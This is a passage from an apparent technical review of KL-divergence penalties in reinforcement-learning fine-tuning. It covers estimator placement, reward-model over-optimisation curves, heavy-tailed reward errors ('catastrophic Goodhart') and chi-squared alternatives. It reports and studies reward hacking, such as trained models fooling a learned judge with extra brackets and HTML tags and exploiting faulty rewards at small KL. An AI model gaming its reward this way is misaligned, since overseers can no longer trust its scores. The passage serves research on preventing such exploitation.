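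Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived these gradients for whole answers and tested the four placements. They trained the open language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems and checked the final answers with a program. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and drew fresh samples from the current model for every update.

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β for both models. With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs and three of the four Llama runs were unstable. The added noise is a plausible cause, since this placement should otherwise behave like training without a penalty. The other two placements were stable, and k1 in the reward gave the more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss was:

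| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. They also tested Qwen at β = 0.1 with the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. In this setup, both k1 and k3 outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

Part of the advantage may come from a weaker penalty. In the two-option example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as the exact KL at the same β. Accuracy fell as β rose for both stable placements, so the stronger pull would make k3 in the loss do worse even if its gradient were otherwise harmless. Comparing the models at the same measured KL divergence would separate the effect of penalty strength from that of other problems with the gradient.

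The rewards in these experiments came from exact checkers, so the results concern accuracy and stability, not protection against a faulty reward. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no KL penalty did best.

### Samples from an older copy of the model

Large training runs often draw answers from a copy of the model that is several updates old, so averaging k3 over those answers no longer gives the current model's KL divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's penalty omits the necessary correction, which is to multiply k3 by the sampled token's importance weight, w = p/p_old.

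The weight w affects the gradient even when the copy is up to date and w equals 1. Differentiating w·k3 gives one term from k3 and one from w, which are the loss and reward terms from before. In the two-option example, they are 0.40 and −0.20, which add up to the correct gradient of 0.20.

This corrects the gradient for each token given the text before it. Correcting for the whole answer would require multiplying the weights of all its tokens. If each weight typically differs from 1 by 5%, the product over 500 tokens typically differs from 1 by a factor of about three, which makes the estimate very noisy.

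Zhang and colleagues combined their corrected gradients with a new way of clipping the weights and regular updates of the reference model. Their method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, another reinforcement-learning method, on problems from the American mathematics competition AIME. It reached 52% on the 2025 problems, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. Because the method changes several things at once, we cannot tell from these scores how much the corrected KL term contributes.

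Shah and colleagues tested old samples more directly, without the correction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles with a small penalty (β = 0.005) and set the sampling copy's lag to 5, 10 or 20. Training was unstable when they used no penalty, put k1 in the loss, or put k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although neither gives an exact gradient for old samples. The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems with a lag setting of 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the more accurate model.

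## How much departure is too much, and how is the penalty set?

The best penalty strength depends on how far a model can move before the proxy reward stops tracking the true objective. Finding that point takes many measurements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human raters.

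### The over-optimisation curves

Their stand-in, the "gold" reward, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d = √KL, where KL is the reverse KL from the initial model, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

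Best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and b (not the penalty strength β) determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the initial model.

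Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Around the peak, each curve has the same shape whatever the constants are:

| KL compared with the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

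Missing the best KL by a factor of two therefore costs little, but a large overshoot can cancel the whole gain.

The best-of-n KL needs no measurement. If we rank the base model's outputs by reward and write U for an output's percentile, between 0 and 1, then best-of-n multiplies the probability of that output by nUⁿ⁻¹. The average of log U over the winning outputs is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

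The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two outputs tie, and ties make the true value smaller.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Some of the changes it makes to a model add to the divergence but have nothing to do with the reward, so a KL that is safe for one method is not necessarily safe for another.

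### Does a penalty do better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs. When they separately compared several penalty strengths, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably change the gold reward at that KL. It only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

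The image experiments earlier in this report are compatible with true quality depending on KL alone, even though Flow-GRPO models with a penalty had better held-out scores than models without one. Those comparisons matched models on proxy reward, not KL, and a penalised model reaches a given proxy reward at a lower KL. If both models are past the KL at which true quality peaks, the one with the lower KL should have the higher true quality.

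### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment on a small Qwen2.5 model, with five seeds per method and no KL penalty. The gold reward peaked at 27 nats for PPO and 39 nats for GRPO. By then the proxy reward had risen about twice as much as the gold reward. The paper's own method allows for larger reward errors on prompts where the model has moved further, as measured by KL divergence. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, at 32 nats, compared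 with 1.27 for GRPO. The paper did not compare this method with an ordinary KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a bound for M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from counting the relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N independent Gaussian scores is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once the budget K reaches log(pM), increasing it cannot help, and ten times as much data raises this limit by only 2.3 nats.

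The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise, so the experiments matter. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The benefit of more data clearly grows slowly, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weak, although somewhat stronger for the two larger proxies.

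These tests used best-of-N and reweighted samples, not a model trained by reinforcement learning. Even with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the data term is only 13 nats, about half the KL at which PPO peaked in the benchmark above. So the bound is a better guide to how the KL budget should grow with data than to how many nats the budget should be.

### Penalties, caps and adaptive controllers

An engineer can set a KL budget directly by maximising the average reward subject to KL ≤ K. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with β chosen so that its KL equals K. This β is the slope of the best achievable average reward as a function of K, so raising K by one nat would increase that reward by about β.

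For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). A cap of K nats corresponds to β = σ/√(2K). Halving β quadruples the KL in this case. In the tennis example, it raised the KL from 0.30 to 2.21 nats, a factor of about seven. β alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a model will move.

Doubling every reward doesn't change the optimum under a KL cap, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β. With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a cap on the average KL, and the model moves further from the pretrained distribution on prompts where rewards vary more. Giving every prompt its own cap would require a different β for each.

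Adaptive controllers adjust β during training to reach a chosen KL. Ziegler and colleagues used one for the GPT-2 experiments described in the previous section. After each batch it applies

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e), with e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the KL is 15 nats and the target is 10, e is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 batches. The controller also lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, which pushes the model out to the target even if true quality peaked at a lower KL. The target must therefore come from an independent measurement of quality.

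### Resetting the reference

Some language-model runs also reset the reference model during training, as GARDO does for images. The optimum after k rounds is again the same as the optimum of a single round at β/k. In the Gaussian example with reward 2x and β = 1, each round shifts the mean by 2, and the KL from the latest reference is 2 nats. After five rounds, the mean is 10 and the KL from the original model is 50 nats.

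Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model between rounds can increase the total gain. If the distances covered in k equal rounds add up to d, as they did in the Gaussian example, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts a total gain of d(a − b log d + b log k). Each doubling of k then adds 0.69 × b × d, though Gao and colleagues expect this to fail when the rounds become very short.

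Resets can help even without new data. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. Adding resets to GRPO raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62% to 78%. Two other models also had large gains, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had none. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets. Since resets and a smaller β have the same optimum, the advantage must come from the path training takes.

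### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the shape of the reward around the trained model. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a proxy reward that jumps sharply between them must be wrong somewhere. Sharp peaks in the proxy reward are therefore suspect, and long training within each round tends to settle on flatter peaks.

They then target flatness directly by maximising E[r] − γ‖∇J‖², where J is the average proxy reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update computes the gradient at the current weights and again after a small step along it. They use the difference between the two to work out how to change the weights so that the gradient shrinks. In their mathematics runs, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible next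 to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models. AlpacaFarm scores are win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. GSM8K scores are true accuracy on school mathematics problems after training with rewards from either a rule-based check or a small language model.

| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
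|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | not tested | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | not tested | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | not tested | 41.0% |
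| GSM8K, model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not tested | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. The 0.5B results on GSM8K average three seeds, and the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times for AlpacaFarm at 1.5B. The other rows appear to come from single runs. No model was larger than 3B, and the theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong.

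Whether the KL penalty helps depends on the reward. It helped whenever a learned model supplied the score. Without the penalty, the 1.5B model's accuracy under the model judge fell to 1.9%, and Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. With the rule-based check, the penalty made no difference at 1.5B and lowered accuracy by eight percentage points at 0.5B.

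### Why many reasoning models train without the penalty

A similar contrast helps explain why many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL term since 2025. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Its reward is +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO from the same base model. The paper attributes this gain to other changes and does not test the KL term separately.

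In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B base model using ordinary PPO without a KL term, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their model outperformed DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run from the same base model in a tenth of the training steps.

An exact check removes much of the reason for a penalty, because the model can't raise its score beyond that of a correct answer. Under GRPO, a question also stops changing the model when every sampled answer to it is right, because the advantages are then all zero. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) tests PPO without a KL term on arithmetic puzzles. The model kept improving with the true reward, but with a learned reward model it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting performance.

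The pace of training is the main remaining limit on departure in these recipes. DAPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 28% within a batch. At that rate, a token with a probability of 1% could pass 50% after 16 batches. Hu and colleagues update the policy only once per batch, so clipping never takes effect. Instead, a small learning rate (0.000001) and the number of training steps, about 1,200 for the 32B model, limit departure.

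Direct tests of dropping the penalty have given different results. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a KL loss rapidly pulled the model back to its reference, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that the model's AIME score stalled. That test put the k3 estimator in the loss, where its gradient is wrong for reverse KL, so a correctly placed penalty might have done less harm. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports almost no difference for Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

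*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about space and distance in videos easily collapsed without the penalty, and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With rewards of around 1, such a small β hardly constrains the optimum, so its benefit must have been to steady the training.

Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose 20% of the base model's answers are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the check. Both kinds get a reward of 1, so the tilt keeps their ratio at 4 to 1, and one accepted answer in five is wrong at every β. As β shrinks, wrong answers that pass the check rise from 5% toward 20% of all answers.

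In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because the training record would be the same if the correct and incorrect accepted answers were swapped. This limit also applies to KL penalties. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are actually correct.

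### Strong and weak base models

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why the penalty helps in some studies and hurts in others in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They model planning as finding a path through a network of nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. They prove that without a penalty, the model's choices among valid next steps become less even on average, and that this continues after it has stopped making mistakes. With a penalty, each next step that keeps a positive probability ends up with a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(s/β), where s is the chance that the step leads to a valid path.

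Suppose one next step always succeeds, the alternatives always fail, and β = 0.5. If the base model chooses the good step half the time, the tuned model chooses it 88% of the time. If the base model chooses it 1% of the time, the tuned model reaches only 7%. The penalty preserves valid options that a capable base model already uses, but holds back those that a weak base model rarely tries. How weak the base model can be before this becomes a problem depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same 1% would rise to more than 99%.

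The experiments used a one-layer transformer and a random network of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model eventually produced only one path for each pair of nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs declined. With the penalty, it still produced many paths per pair but made more mistakes in training. Because the model was so small, these results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a large model.

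### Practice in 2026

The KL penalty remains standard when the reward is learned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty against the supervised fine-tuned model as typical of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Practice varies when the reward is checkable. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, which has no KL term, by default. Ackermann and colleagues report that the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it.

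In *CARE-RFT* (2026), training with a reverse-KL penalty preserved factual accuracy and the match between a model's confidence and its correctness, but gave smaller gains in mathematics than training without the penalty. When they have no answer key, some researchers use the model's own confidence as the reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a KL penalty delayed the collapse of such training but did not prevent it.

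## Can a model exploit a faulty reward while its KL stays small?

In the experiments of the previous section, true quality fell only after the KL divergence had grown large. A small KL limits how much the probability of any event can change. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's KL from the pretrained model is 0.01 nats, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most about seven percentage points. But training maximises the average reward, which a few outputs with enormous rewards can dominate.

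### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. Their results depend on the tails of these quantities. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

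Their Theorem 1 states that if the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target and any KL limit, however small, some distribution has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base model below the limit. The construction raises the probability that U exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Outputs above the threshold have rewards of at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

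Suppose that under the base model P(U > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1, which gives an average reward of 2. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | New average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 22.0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

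In the middle row, the average reward rises elevenfold at a KL divergence of 0.011 nats. With the same KL divergence, the mean of a standard normal distribution can shift by only 0.15.

In that row, 999 outputs in 1,000 come from almost the same distribution as before, so average true quality barely changes unless the remaining outputs are extremely good or bad. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the proxy reward rises without limit but true quality ends up no better than the base model's. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The outputs need not be harmful, but if the harm from rare outputs is itself heavy-tailed, the same construction can also greatly lower average quality with almost no KL.

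If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, no KL penalty, however strong, can prevent the model from exploiting a faulty reward while its KL stays small. The normalising constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. If we multiply the probability of every complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward, the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. A model that predicts one token at a time can represent the new distribution of texts.

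### When a small KL does limit the damage

An inequality that Wang and colleagues use in their May 2026 paper on robust rewards explains why the tails matter. For any quantity X and any λ > 0,

E_p[X] ≤ (1/λ) { KL(p ‖ p_base) + log E_base[exp(λX)] }

For a standard normal X, the logarithm is λ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives E_p[X] ≤ √(2 KL), which is the 0.15 above. For a heavy-tailed X, the logarithm is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no bound. Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues shows that in the light-tailed case, a limit on KL also limits the average, and the possible gain vanishes as KL goes to zero.

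Light tails alone do not make optimisation worthwhile, so Theorem 4 also assumes that true quality V and error X are independent under the base model. Because exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), the tilt then changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if the reward had no error. If quality has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This argument needs Z to be finite at every β, which is not true for some light-tailed rewards. For a generator whose outputs follow N(0, 1), the reward x² is light-tailed, but Z is infinite whenever β is 2 or less.

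Independence is the less realistic assumption. In the tennis example, the entire error falls on the picture with the worst true quality. Kwa and colleagues also show that having errors that average to zero at every level of quality is not enough. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs with V in that range, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because a higher V within the range still makes a high score more likely.)

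### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A bounded reward rules out the extreme case. If rewards span a range R, the average can rise by at most R√(KL/2). With a checker that returns 0 or 1, the average can therefore rise by at most about 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 nats. Any reward model that reads texts of limited length is technically bounded, but the bound may be too high to help. Engineers can also clip the reward, but this causes problems when extreme values matter. For example, clipping would penalize a trading program no more for an enormous loss than for one at the clipping limit.

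Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's rewards for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random tokens was ambiguous.

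Random samples contain few extreme values, so they also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with an average of −0.3329 for ordinary outputs, but its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70. For a model that produces this sequence 1% of the time,

KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

gain in reward ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026

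(The paper prints a minus sign in place of each plus, which would make the KL negative and the gain 0.019, but its stated results match the plus signs.) The gain is very small for a KL of 13.35 nats. With the same KL, a model could sample only from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts, which for normally distributed rewards means scores more than 4.6 standard deviations above the average.

Heavy tails are unlikely within the range these tests could sample. But in the worked example, the outputs with faulty rewards had a probability of 1 in 100 million under the base model, so 16,000 samples would almost certainly contain none of them. A reward model could look normal in such a sample and still have a few enormous errors.

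The same rarity protects a model trained by reinforcement learning, because the model has to sample an output before it can reinforce it. Two million samples would have a 2% chance of including an output that rare. Methods that differentiate the reward, such as DRaFT, are more vulnerable because they can follow its gradient towards high-scoring outputs without sampling one first. Kwa and colleagues say that the low-KL solutions are only one family of high-reward solutions, and that in practice reward and KL would more likely grow together.

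Their evidence also suggests that heavy tails do not explain ordinary over-optimisation. They attribute Gao and colleagues' curves to dependence between error and quality, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### When the base model is an imperfect imitator

Even when the reward is well behaved, the base model is a problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the KL penalty measures the tuned model's distance from a model that only imitates people. But we want the tuned model to avoid things those people would never do.

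Pretraining keeps the forward divergence KL(people ‖ base) small, but the base model can still give some probability to behaviour that people never show. If that probability is 1%, the forward divergence is only 0.01 nats. A tuned model that always behaves this way is log 100 = 4.6 nats from the base model, while its divergence from people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where an imitator has little evidence about what people would do. Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that gives every computable hypothesis about human behaviour a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the hypothesis's program. Every hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some new event occurs, then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its prior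 weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both predict the same behaviour until the event, so past data cannot reduce that ratio. When the event happens, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ), so a tuned model that always switches has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69Δ nats.

More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows extremely slowly.

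The theorem is more worrying when Δ is small. If Δ is 20 bits, the switch would need only 14 nats. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, far above the 27 to 45 nats at which quality peaked for the methods in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. However, the theorem's budget covers an agent's whole lifetime rather than one answer. The extra program has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good policies. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of this program small but don't give its length in bits.

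Their experiment tests a weaker claim, that simple behaviour unlike a human's needs little KL. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, both as a student and as the base model for a teacher. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. The researchers designed a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty.

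With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's transcripts to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

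Cohen and colleagues note that if the tuned model always shows a behaviour at a KL of 10 nats, the base model must show it with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. They doubt that teachers repeatedly answer with silence in that many real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. A per-token average can therefore hide a large change that happens once and then persists. The theorem's more alarming implications also depend on the best ways of exploiting a reward being simple, which the experiment does not test.

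One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about how people act. If one plausible hypothesis gives an action 2% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero, and any model that might take the action has infinite KL relative to the imitator. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people it imitates. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

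### Small changes to actions, large changes to states

A system that acts over many steps can also gradually drift into unfamiliar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies penalties on the average divergence between the tuned and base models' action distributions.

If a system's state changes at each step by an amount drawn from N(0, 1), and tuning shifts this distribution to N(0.2, 1), the divergence is 0.02 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the state has moved by 200 on average, more than six times the base model's standard deviation of 32. A control cost would include the full 20 nats accumulated over the path, but the average per step is still 0.02.

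Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. If a tuned controller gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base controller's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The researchers also prove that for any penalty based on an f-divergence between action distributions, at any scale, there is an environment where a model can score higher than the base model on the penalised objective but earn a lower true reward.

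They propose penalising the occupancy measure instead, which is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a system spends in each state taking each action. Their measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p ‖ p_base) = E_p[ p/p_base ] − 1

Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base model's behaviour, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be their standard deviations there. Then

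(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/c) { (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) χ²) }

In the tennis example, the correlation is 0.69. At β = 1, χ² is 1.4, and the inequality guarantees a rise in true quality of at least 0.06; the actual rise is 0.07. At β = 0.5, χ² is 34, and the inequality allows a fall of up to 0.62; the actual fall is 0.56. Someone who knew the correlation on ordinary samples could have accepted the first model and questioned the second without scoring either model's outputs for true quality.

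Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − c²). A weaker correlation therefore requires a stronger penalty, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also explains. In the tennis example, λ is 0.38, and the optimum produces the well-composed photo 88% of the time and the garish picture 12%. Its average true quality is 1.75. The KL penalty at β = 1 gives the same share of garish pictures but an average true quality of 1.35. However, the χ² optimum never produces the plain photo, which makes up 70% of the base model's output.

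The occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the tuned system's states and actions from the base system's, and use its output to estimate the ratio. They compared penalties in four simulated control tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

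| Task | Base | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, moving the penalty from actions to occupancy accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the choice of divergence hardly mattered. The divergence mattered more in the tomato task. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which engineers would not normally have. The guarantee can also be uninformative, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the lower bound never rises above zero.

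For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the action is the whole answer, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy. In this setting, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

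### Why chi-squared is stricter than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak even for single answers. Their reason is that χ² controls how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the base model's outputs to the tuned model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under p ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × mean squared error under p_base )

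For the tennis example at β = 0.5, the right-hand side is √(34.8 × 0.16) = 2.36, and the actual average error is 2.35.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence also prevents most of the exploitation that Kwa and colleagues found. All three rows of the heavy-tail table have a χ² of about 100, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence. In general, the average reward can rise by at most σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the base model. This bound requires a finite variance, and a tail of 1/t² is just heavy enough to make the variance infinite. With a tail of 1/t³, σ is 0.87 and a χ² of 100 allows a gain of at most 8.7, whereas a KL limit still allows an arbitrarily large gain.

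Huang and colleagues use a penalty that adds χ² and KL. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal model can multiply an output's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. When R/β = 10, those limits are about 11 and 22,000. Their training method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing each log(p/p_base) with p/p_base + log(p/p_base).

An example with four possible answers illustrates the difference. A safe answer has a quality of 0.5 and a base probability of 1/2. Two rare answers, one excellent (quality 1) and one bad (quality 0), each have a base probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The fourth answer has a quality of 0 and the remaining probability. With n = 1,000, the chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about 14%, and the fitted reward may then fail to distinguish the excellent answer from the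 bad one.

If it does, a KL penalty at β = 0.05 gives the bad answer a probability of 96%, and average quality falls to 0.02. With the combined penalty at the same β, the probability is 0.5% and average quality is 0.497. Using the same β for both exaggerates the gap, since the KL penalty reaches a quality of 0.47 at its best β for this case. That is still about ten times as far below the safe answer's quality as the combined penalty's 0.497.

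Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained with χPO does nearly as well as any alternative that the data cover well. The error shrinks as 1/√n, but its constant grows as e^(2R), so the guarantee is loose when rewards span a wide range. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

### Changing what the model optimises

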